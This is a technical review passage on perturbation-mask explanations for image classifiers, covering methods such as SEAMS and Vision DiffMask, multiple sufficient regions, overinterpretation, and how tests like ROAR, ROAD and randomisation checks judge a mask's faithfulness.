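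This worst-case result rules out a fast general method with a useful guarantee. It uses specially built classifiers, so it doesn't show that the problem is equally hard for networks trained on photographs.

Macdonald and colleagues therefore approximated the solution by replacing the set with a soft mask, adding a size penalty and running gradient descent. To avoid sampling, they estimated the mean and variance of the output layer by layer, treating the values in each layer as normally distributed. On 50 handwritten digits, restoring pixels in the order their method ranked them reduced the distortion faster than using the ranking from any other method they tested. On 50 small colour photographs, their ranking was best only while few pixels were visible. The random pixels in both tests followed the statistics of the training images but did not form realistic pictures. According to *The Mathematics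 of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later versions allow distributions that fit the data better.

### SEAMS: a mask with a learnable budget

Trędowicz and colleagues' method, SEAMS, searches for a sufficient region directly. Each pixel has a free value $\ell$, and the whole image shares a budget $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$u = \log(1+e^{\ell}), \qquad \bar u = \alpha\,\frac{u}{\operatorname{mean}(u)}, \qquad M = \min(\bar u,\, 1)$$

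The first step makes every value positive, the second scales the values so that their average is $\alpha$, and the third caps them at 1. SEAMS then mixes the original image with a distorted copy and a heavily blurred copy.

$$\tilde x = M\odot x + M''\odot x_{\text{dist}} + N\odot x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad M'' = \min(1-M,\, \alpha), \quad N = 1-M-M''$$

To make the distorted copy, the program rotates, swirls and recolours the photograph at random and covers parts of it with grey rectangles. Four pixels with invented values and a budget of 0.5 show the arithmetic:

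| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free value $\ell$ | 6.00 | 0.54 | −0.20 | −0.71 |
| Positive value $u$ | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Scaled to an average of 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Share of the original ($M$) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Share of the distorted copy ($M''$) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of the blurred copy ($N$) | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

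The pixels compete for the budget. If $u$ for pixel 1 rises from 6 to 8, the mask values of the other three fall to 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. Trędowicz and colleagues credit this competition for making the masks nearly binary without sorting. The budget is only an upper limit on the area. With $u = 6$ for pixel 1, the mask averages 0.375 because that pixel's share is capped at 1.

The search minimises

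$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\big[\|g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde x)) - g(x)\|^2\big] + 2\alpha$$

where $g$ is whatever output the user wants to preserve and $\mathcal{A}$ is a random crop, rotation, flip or colour change. Unlike the basic preservation game, this loss also penalises a score that rises above the original. The standard search starts with a mask value of 0.25 everywhere and takes 2,000 iterations. At each one, the program draws four new distorted copies, averages the loss over the four mixed images and updates the pixel values and the budget. One image takes about 40 seconds.

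The distorted copy is meant to stop the search from relying on textures and colours that survive blurring. But its share of the removed pixels can't exceed the budget. For class probabilities, the final budget averaged below 2% of the image, so by then the removed pixels are almost entirely blur.

On ten images, the average class probability was 0.934 when blur filled the removed area and 0.682 when grey did. For a photograph of a coucal, a type of bird, it was 1.000 with blur and 0.261 with grey. The selected pixels were therefore sufficient only together with the blurred scene around them, as Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing these results with the probability for the fully blurred photograph would show how much the selected pixels added.

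### Three outputs, three masks

The choice of $g$ determines which output a region must preserve. SEAMS can preserve the probability of one class, the network's embedding of the whole image, or its patch tokens, which represent the image piece by piece.

In a photograph of a sundae, a small vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" covered the white scoop with a budget of 1.6%, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" covered the brown drizzle with a budget of 1.4%. The mask that preserved the embedding needed a budget of 10.5% and covered both the scoop and the drizzle. A user who saw only one of these masks could not tell what the network had used for the other outputs.

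The average budgets for ten images also differed:

| Output preserved | Vision transformer (ViT-S/16) | Convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Tiny) |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Embedding | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Patch tokens | 6.3% | 6.9% |

These sizes are not directly comparable, because the penalty of $2\alpha$ stays the same while the outputs have different scales. For "ice cream", losing the class entirely adds at most 0.47², or 0.22, to the loss. A budget above 11% would add more than that, however well the mask preserved the class. When the output is an embedding, the loss from failing to preserve it has no such fixed limit.

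The three kinds of mask have similar insertion and deletion scores. For the vision transformer, the insertion and deletion scores were 0.822 and 0.257 for the class probability, 0.814 and 0.267 for the embedding, and 0.789 and 0.284 for the patch tokens. The scores varied far more between images than between kinds of mask.

### Better at preserving than at removing

Trędowicz and colleagues also compared SEAMS with other methods on a larger transformer, ViT-B/16. The last two columns below come from ROAD, a test that fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. DAVE is a gradient-based method for vision transformers. All values are percentages.

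| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Class probability with the top 10% kept (higher is better) | Average probability as the top pixels disappear (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | **64.9** | **74.2** | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 57.7 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 53.2 | 42.8 | **27.4** |
| Extremal perturbations | 48.8 | 23.7 | 44.4 |

SEAMS did best at preserving the class but ranked fourth of ten methods at removing it. Redundant evidence would produce this pattern. In photographs of several strawberries or monitors, for example, SEAMS often marked only one or a few of them.

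A high score for the top 10% doesn't require a well-chosen region, because ROAD can reconstruct much of the picture from scattered pixels. In a separate test with the smaller transformer, SEAMS pixels kept the class probability at 58.8%, while randomly scattered pixels kept it at 51.6%.

### Different networks, different regions

SEAMS masks for the transformer and the convolutional network overlapped very little. For class probabilities, their intersection was only 13% of their union, while masks from repeated runs on the same network overlapped by 60% to 62%. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence.

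The repeated runs are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The algorithm starts every run from the same uniform mask, although the paper describes the masks as stable across random initialisations. The runs differ only in their random distortions, blur and crops, so they don't test whether a search that started from a different mask would find another region.

Another experiment in the paper also weakens the conclusion. Using 10% of the pixels, the transformer gave the class a probability of 60.3% with the convolutional network's mask and 58.8% with its own. The convolutional network gave it 53.6% with the transformer's mask and 67.7% with its own. The transformer could evidently use the other network's region about as well as its own. The small overlap therefore shows that the searches chose different regions, but it doesn't show that each network needs the region chosen for it.

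### Masks for transformers and for networks without labels

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) trains a masker for vision transformers. Small networks called gates use the transformer's internal layers to predict which patches to keep. The final mask is the product of the gates' outputs, so a single gate can remove a patch. A learned vector, the same for all images, replaces the removed patches, because a transformer processes black patches as information.

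Training minimises the number of kept patches while limiting how far the predicted probabilities may move:

$$\min\ \|z\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \hat P) \le 0.1$$

$\|z\|_0$ is the number of patches with a non-zero mask value, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $\hat P$. If the transformer originally gave one class a probability of 1, the limit allows that probability to fall to about 0.905. The user sets the acceptable change in the output, much like the limit $\epsilon$ in the rate-distortion function, and training adjusts the weight needed to enforce it.

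In the same paper, Nalmpantis and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer. A transformer learned to count the red squares in a 3 × 3 grid of coloured squares and was always right. They expected a correct mask to show either all the red squares or all the others. In their examples, only Vision DiffMask did this consistently.

The replacement determines which of these two answers is correct. The red squares are sufficient if the transformer treats the learned vector as "not red", and the other squares are sufficient if it treats the vector as "red". If random colours fill the gaps, neither set determines the count, because some of the new squares may be red.

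On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Vision DiffMask had the same strengths as SEAMS. It ranked first of four methods when Nalmpantis and colleagues removed the least important patches first, but third by both measures when they removed the most important first.

Møller and colleagues developed masks for models trained without labels. They smooth a coarse mask to avoid artefacts. According to Karimzadeh and colleagues, who adapted the idea for their contours, these masks are also used in both the preservation and deletion games, with the network's embedding replacing the class score.

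### Several sufficient regions in one image

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, defined a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that leads to the same decision when all the others are missing. For an image, the search works backwards:

1. Try removing each remaining pixel and find the one whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence least.
2. Remove that pixel and repeat until none are left.
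3. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 99%.

The restored pixels form one subset, and the method can then search the rest of the image for another. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) lists three conditions for a complete collection: each subset must reach the threshold, no smaller part of a subset may reach it, and the pixels outside the collection must fall below it.

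The subsets in such a collection cannot overlap, so it can miss valid explanations. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives an example with three true-or-false inputs, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. The classifier outputs $X$ if $Z$ is true and $Y$ if $Z$ is false. When all three are true, $X$ and $Z$ together guarantee the output, and so do $X$ and $Y$. Both pairs contain $X$, so a collection without overlap can hold only one of them.

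The number of sufficient sets can grow exponentially. If a classifier needs at least one pixel from each of 20 separate pairs and all 40 are present, there are $2^{20}$ minimal sufficient sets, more than a million.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted sufficient regions in 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 7 × 7 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of VGG's original confidence. Their beam search holds up to 15 sets at a time, adds a patch to each and keeps the most promising results. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image. Using regions of this size, Grad-CAM and I-GOS could explain only about 50% of the photographs.

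The number of distinct regions is less certain, because two tables in the paper disagree. One reports an average of 1.87 regions per image when no patches may overlap, and says that two is the most common number. The other gives these shares of images:

| Distinct regions found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared patches | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| At most one shared patch | 59% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

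By these shares, most images had only one region, and the average without overlap would be closer to 1.2, but 18% of the images had at least two separate regions. The true numbers may be higher, because these are only the regions that one search found on a coarse grid. The numbers also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Shitole and colleagues used black patches for the main results and found that smaller regions were sufficient with blur.

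Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, present MULTEX, a program that derives several explanations from a single ranking of the pixels by causal responsibility. In the theory it uses, a pixel has a responsibility of $1/(k+1)$ if at least $k$ other pixels have to change before changing this one would alter the output. In the earlier example where either of two pixels is enough, each gets 1/2, whereas hiding them one at a time gives both zero. MULTEX can extract regions with no overlap or with a chosen amount, and the classifier is more confident on some of these regions than on the original image. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening object that the regions found by Shitole and colleagues are not causal explanations and that people may not accept them as explanations.

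Even a complete list of sufficient regions may not predict the classifier's output when more of the image is visible. Shitole and colleagues assume that adding patches never removes the evidence, but Kelly and Chockler give a counterexample in which showing a few more pixels of a ladybug image changed the label to "eft".

### What people learn from more than one region

Shitole and colleagues displayed up to three regions per image in a graph. Below each region, the graph shows versions with one patch removed and the classifier's confidence for each. They asked 60 students which of two partly covered photographs the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. Out of ten questions, students answered an average of 8.6 correctly with the graph, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, compared with 5 expected from guessing.

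*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, by the same research group, reports that average accuracy was 57% without any explanation, so the single heatmaps did not help. It suggests that the heatmaps may have led people to focus on one region and overlook the others.

The comparison favours the graph because it shows the classifier's confidence for several partly hidden images, and the questions ask about other partly hidden images. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores dropped significantly without the clicking or without the smaller versions. The graph without clicking still beat both heatmaps, so the extra regions and confidence values helped on their own.

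### Confident from pixels that mean nothing to people

Some sufficient regions look like random dots. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for sufficient subsets in CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 1,024 pixels. For three convolutional networks, an average of 22 to 26 pixels was enough for 99% confidence. They call it overinterpretation when pixels that look meaningless to people give a classifier strong evidence for a class.

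They then kept the 5% of pixels that the backward search removed last and blacked out the rest. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full photographs. Four people classified only 19.2% of a sample of such images correctly, and 68.2% when half the pixels were visible.

On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. The selected pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table in an image of a pizza, and in the sky in an image of a traffic light.

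Carter and colleagues argue that these subsets contain real statistical patterns, because new networks can learn from them. They trained networks on only the selected 5% of each training photograph and tested them on the selected 5% of new photographs. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network that chose the pixels | ResNet20 trained on them | ResNet18 trained on them | VGG16 trained on them |
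|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |
| None (full photographs) | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |

The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels. ResNet20 was more accurate with 5% of the pixels chosen by ResNet18 (94.88%) than with complete photographs (92.52%). The most likely explanation is encoding, since ResNet18 had seen the whole photograph and its choice of pixels could convey its prediction to ResNet20. Newly trained networks reached only 50% to 54% with 5% of pixels chosen at random, which cannot convey a prediction. The experiment therefore does not show that the selected pixels would be enough without the information in their selection.

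On ImageNet, the choice of pixels mattered much less. An Inception v3 trained on a selected 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, and one trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%.

### A flaw in the classifier or an artefact of the edit

According to Carter and colleagues, overinterpretation is a flaw that high test accuracy can hide. The selected pixels keep their original colours, unlike those of an adversarial image. Carter and colleagues also found that the network was less confident about misclassified photographs, which should normally mean that more pixels are needed, yet these photographs had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. This is a sign that small subsets are connected to real errors.

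The competing explanation is that the black pixels make the input off-distribution, and the search selects dots that the network happens to respond to. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels, so a search has many chances to find accidental patterns. Other networks rarely respond to the same dots. A second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first network's subsets.

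Inception v3's results on random pixels also suggest that the network does poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Given a random tenth of each photograph's pixels, the ordinary network classified only 0.75% of the photographs correctly, while the network trained on such images reached 64.5%. The remaining pixels still contained much of the information, but the ordinary network could not use it in this form. Its response to these pixels alone is therefore a poor guide to how it uses them in a complete photograph.

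The location of the pixels can also depend on the search. On ImageNet, the sufficient subsets clustered near the borders, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. They found these subsets with a faster version of the search that follows gradients and removes 100 pixels at a time. On CIFAR-10, a gradient-based search also tended to select pixels near the edges, while the original search on the same ResNet18 did not. Both searches found sufficient subsets, so the clustering may reflect the search more than the classifier.

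A network that is 99% sure of a class from two dozen dots is overconfident on such inputs, whatever the reason. Whether it also relied on those dots in the original photograph is a separate question. To show that it did, one would have to change only those dots in the photograph and see whether the output changes.

Carter and colleagues blacked out a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing, and the sufficient subsets became larger. Blacking out pixels may have broken up misleading patterns, or it may only have made black pixels familiar. ResNet18's accuracy on photographs with noise, blur and other damage rose from 75.1% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 95.2% to 94.2%. Familiarity with black pixels is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the improvement extended to other types of damage.

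## Testing whether a mask is faithful

An edit that changes a classifier's output does not show what the classifier used in the unedited photograph. Researchers disagree about how to test whether a mask shows this. Zhang and Günther (2026) write in *FAME* that visual explanations still have no universally accepted metric. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful. Some of this disagreement arises because the tests measure different things.

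### Localisation and the dumbbell problem

Fong gives the example of a classifier that has learned to associate dumbbells with arms because its training photographs often show someone holding the weight. The arm lies outside the annotation, as does the road in Petsiuk and colleagues' example of cars. A faithful map that highlights the arm therefore misses in the pointing game, while an object detector would score a hit without ever running the classifier.

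Suppose the classifier relies mainly on the arm in 60 of 100 photographs and on the dumbbell in the other 40. A perfectly faithful map scores about 40%. A map that always marks the dumbbell scores 100%, although it is wrong about what the classifier mainly relies on in 60 photographs. A faithful map scores lower the more biased the classifier is, so the test is least useful for heavily biased classifiers, which are the ones an explanation would help most with.

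A map whose highest point misses the annotated object is less credible only if there is separate evidence that the classifier uses that object. Localisation can still reveal that a map doesn't depend on the class. For example, if a dog and a cat are far apart in a photograph, a map with the same highest point for both classes must miss at least one of them.

The test favours masks that cover whole objects, which is probably why Fong and Vedaldi's five-class masks did better on it than their standard ones.

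### Deletion and insertion: scoring a mask by its own objective

Deletion curves avoid the dumbbell problem because they depend on the classifier's output. Fong therefore considers deletion a proper test of fidelity, but warns that it favours some kinds of methods.

Masks optimised for deletion have an obvious advantage. Let $m_k$ be the mask that removes the highest-ranked pixels up to step $k$ of the test. The deletion score is roughly

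$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_c(\Phi(x; m_k))$$

The deletion game searches for a mask $m$ that minimises $f_c(\Phi(x;m))$ plus penalties. If the test uses the same classifier, photograph and pixel replacement as the search, a good score mainly shows that the search worked. It confirms the mask's prediction about one kind of edit, but it doesn't show that another method's map is less faithful, because that map wasn't optimised to minimise this quantity.

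The saliency metric has the same problem. Phang and colleagues compared maskers trained with one objective each. The one trained only to keep the class recognisable from the visible region scored best, which they attribute to this objective's similarity to the metric. Fong adds that the deletion test can favour greedy methods such as XRAI, which build up a region in much the same way as the test removes one.

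Testing with both deletion and insertion helps expose artefacts, as it did for the finest-grained 2017 masks, which removed the class well but restored it poorly. But methods such as iGOS++ optimise for both, so a fairer comparison would replace pixels with content that none of the methods used when searching for their masks.

The spacing of the deleted pixels also affects the score. In a 224 × 224 image, 1,024 pixels can form a single 32 × 32 square or a grid made of every seventh pixel in each direction. Both remove 2% of the image, but the grid disturbs the texture everywhere, which can lower the score in a way that a smooth mask cannot. Fong points out that pixelated maps therefore have an advantage in deletion tests, and that removing disconnected patches can itself create artefacts.

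### ROAR: remove the pixels and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much removing scattered pixels lowers accuracy by itself. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%, much like the Inception v3 that Carter and colleagues trained on random pixels. The original network had therefore failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

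Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the edited training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images. A larger fall in accuracy means a better map.

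Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and level of removal, and compared every method with a random ranking and an edge detector.

They first checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, four of which were informative. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless features first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not drop until all 12 were gone.

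On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, the gradient map, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both combine gradients from several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad computes their variance. Both tended to remove whole objects, which Hooker and colleagues could not explain.

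They did not test any optimised masks. Testing them on ImageNet would require masks for 1,281,167 training photographs. At 15 seconds each, the 2017 search would take about 220 days on one graphics card before any retraining began.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10 and included extremal perturbations. With integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did far better than these and slightly better than the paper's own method. Smoothing the maps from the paper's method closed the gap, so part of the advantage probably came from smoothness.

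### Retraining changes what the test measures

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images but replaces the classifier whose behaviour the mask is supposed to explain. For the classifier that tells cows from camels only by the background, a faithful map marks the meadow. If ROAR removes the meadow from every cow photograph, the new network can learn to recognise the cow, and accuracy stays high. The faithful map gets a bad score because the photographs contain other evidence that the original classifier ignored.

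*GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a data set. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network in the test is not the one that produced the maps, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The cow example is also a counterexample to this argument. A map that marked both the animal and the meadow would lower accuracy the most, although one of the two was irrelevant to the original classifier.

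Masks that cover all the available evidence do well in this test. Preservation masks do badly when evidence is redundant, because they cover only part of it and leave the rest in place. Phang and colleagues found that both of their maskers passed, but that removing the pixels chosen by the classifier-agnostic one hurt the new networks' performance more, as expected of a masker designed to find evidence any classifier could use.

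The shape of the removed region also has a large effect. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species. Neither choice used any information about a classifier. The retrained networks had these accuracies:

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
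| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle scores far better on ROAR than scattered random pixels do. So a method that scores no better than those pixels may have failed only because its maps are also scattered.

Song and colleagues also proved that a map's ROAR score can improve while the map loses all information about the model. In their example, an image has two random binary pixels, and its label equals pixel 1. The original map depends on the model and sometimes ranks pixel 1 highest, sometimes pixel 2. A processing step then replaces it with a map that always ranks pixel 1 highest. The new map gets a perfect score because removing pixel 1 always removes the information that determines the label, but this map is the same for every model.

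They found a similar effect with real maps. Slightly blurring the maps lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons across three data sets. Without blurring, differences in the maps' total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods.

If blurring a map improves its score, the test is not necessarily at fault. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, but it may make noisy gradients more accurate, as averaging can for noisy measurements. The random rectangles are stronger evidence against ROAR because they contain no signal that smoothing could recover.

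### ROAD: hide the shape of the mask

The retrained network can also use the shape of the removed region as evidence, much like the predictors that learn a masker's code. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can classify the image from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score.

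Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on black-and-white masks without the images. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

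$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the new pixel gets 80 + 20 = 100. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program sets up one equation for each missing pixel and solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

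Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods under different versions of the test. They measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Neighbour-based fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
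| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, one variant of integrated gradients ranked best of four if the least important pixels were removed first, and worst if the most important were removed first. With the new fill, it ranked best in both orders.

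Rong and colleagues left out retraining because it hardly changed the rankings. This cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Without retraining, the score again measures the original classifier, which I think is the more important benefit for anyone testing a mask.

Agreement between versions of a test does not prove that the rankings are right. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map also improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. The fill can nearly restore an isolated pixel from its neighbours, but in the middle of a large hole it produces only a smooth blend of distant colours, so removal tests that use it favour compact masks over scattered ones.

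The order of removal still matters for preservation masks such as those from SEAMS, which can be correct and still leave redundant evidence elsewhere.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests that compare maps across networks. One is the weight test that Guided Backprop failed. It replaces the learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively across layers or in one layer at a time while the others stay fixed.

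The label test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the connection between the images and their classes, so an explanation method should produce different maps for the two networks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the similarity measures used in these tests, including the rank correlation between pixels and a comparison of local image structure. It also names Guided Grad-CAM, a combination of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM, as a method that fails.

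Fong and colleagues applied the weight test to extremal perturbations, using the hybrid game. They randomised VGG16's weights from the last layer back to the first, and the masks clearly changed. They showed this with example images but did not report a similarity score or a label test.

A mask search should pass, because it runs the classifier at every step and a different classifier gives different gradients. Artefacts would pass too. The marks in the sky that suppressed "maypole" depended on quirks of GoogLeNet's weights, so they would probably stop working on a network with random weights. A program that drew a new random mask each time would also pass.

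Repeating the search on the unchanged network would be a useful control. Byra and Skibbe's masks sometimes did not overlap at all between runs, so a low overlap after randomisation would show little about their method. The masks need to differ more between networks than between runs on the same network.

Phang and colleagues' maskers also passed the weight test. But they take the classifier's internal features as input, so randomising the classifier scrambles that input and would change the masks even if the maskers had only learned to find objects from it.

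Failing the weight test isn't always conclusive either. On tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed, the gradient map and Guided Backprop both passed the test, so it gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

Fong describes such checks as "unit tests", which can detect a specific fault but do not show that a map is good. Two others on Fong's list are relevant to masks. One checks whether the map changes with the class it is supposed to explain. The other checks whether the map stays the same after a constant shift of all pixels that does not affect the classifier.

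For masks, the result of the shift test depends on the replacement. Suppose a second network subtracts a constant $c$ from every pixel and then works exactly like the first. Its output for $x + c$ is the same as the first network's output for $x$, so both should get the same mask. With blur they do, because each blurred pixel is a weighted average and shifts by the same amount:

$$\Phi(x+c;\, m) = \Phi(x;\, m) + c$$

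With a fixed replacement colour $\mu$, the edited image is instead

$$m(x+c) + (1-m)\mu = \big[mx + (1-m)(\mu - c)\big] + c$$

For the second network, this is equivalent to explaining the original photograph using $\mu - c$ as the replacement colour. The best mask may therefore change, even though the two networks process their inputs in the same way.

### Planting the evidence

A more direct approach is to build a task in which the correct answer is known. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) adds objects, such as a dog, to images and checks whether the maps change as they should when the model or the input changes. The test uses the original network and images of the kind it was trained on, so it avoids retraining and unfamiliar holes in the image. It requires only the relative importance of features, not an exact value for each pixel.

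Yona and Greenfeld's tasks use images of two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learns to name the shape and another learns to name the digit, so the same image has a different correct map for each network. An edge detector or a general object detector would produce the same map for both networks, and that map would be wrong for at least one of them. The gradient map and Guided Backprop both highlighted the object that determined the label.

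There is less evidence about masks. Nalmpantis and colleagues used deliberately planted red squares, and Khorram and colleagues used printed characters that were already on chest X-rays. Masks did better than the alternatives in both cases, but the researchers who developed the methods chose these examples. The examples do not establish how often masks find a known cause, or whether masks do so more often than gradient maps.

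A network may not use a cue planted in its training data. Suppose a watermark appears on every training photograph of a horse. Adding the watermark to photographs of other animals would show whether it can trigger the label "horse", and removing it from photographs of horses would show whether the network depends on it. If the network can recognise a horse from either the animal or the watermark, a preservation mask that shows only the animal is correct. For the watermark to be the only correct answer, the network must fail without it.

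The scoring method also has to suit the mask. With the default settings in Facebook's code, the smallest spot in an extremal perturbation has a radius of about 23 pixels and covers about 1,660 pixels. A planted watermark of 12 × 12 pixels covers 144, so even a perfectly centred spot would have only 9% of its area on the watermark. A test that measured the share of the mask on the watermark would give this spot a low score, while one that checked whether the spot's centre fell on the watermark would count it as a success.

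### Whether the maps help people

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested extremal perturbations with human participants. The 320 participants saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw one kind of explanation. The extremal perturbation map was a blurred sum of masks with four different areas, as in the pointing game, so the study did not test the smallest mask that reaches a target score.

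The test images were an even mix of correctly classified photographs, misclassified photographs and adversarial images. Participants had these average accuracies:

| Explanation shown | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map from an object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

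On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. The object detector's map did not depend on the classifier, so any benefit from the other maps may have come from pointing out the main object. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbations did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation.

Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made people more likely to accept the network's label. When most labels are wrong, this would lower accuracy whether or not the maps were faithful.

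They also estimated the results for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that automatically accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a map did better. On dog breeds, the automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse with or without a map.

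Localisation scores barely predicted which maps helped people. The correlation between a map's localisation score and people's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for extremal perturbations on both data sets.

These results do not show that extremal perturbations are unfaithful. The participants had to judge whether a label was correct, which also requires knowing what the dog breeds look like. A map could accurately mark the ear that caused the network to predict the wrong breed and still be useless to someone who doesn't know what that breed's ears look like. Asking people to predict the classifier's response to a new edit, as Shitole and colleagues did, tests more directly whether an explanation conveys how the classifier behaves.

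### What each test can refute

| Test | What stays fixed | What a bad result can refute | Masks it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | The human annotation | That the map finds the annotated object | Masks that cover whole objects |
| Deletion and insertion | The classifier and the replacement | That the marked pixels control the score under this edit | Masks optimised for the same edit; scattered masks in deletion and compact ones in insertion |
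| ROAR | The network's design and training procedure, but not its weights | That the marked pixels hold class information missing from the rest of the image | Smooth masks that cover all redundant evidence |
| ROAD | The classifier and the neighbour-based fill | That the marked pixels control the score under this fill | Compact masks when the marked pixels are removed |
| Weight and label randomisation | The image and the network's design | That the map depends on what the network learned | Almost any mask found by running the classifier, including artefacts |
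| Planted evidence | A cause that the network demonstrably uses | That the method finds this cause | Masks fine enough to fit the planted object |
| User study | The images, labels and confidence scores | That the map helps people with this task | No mask method consistently |
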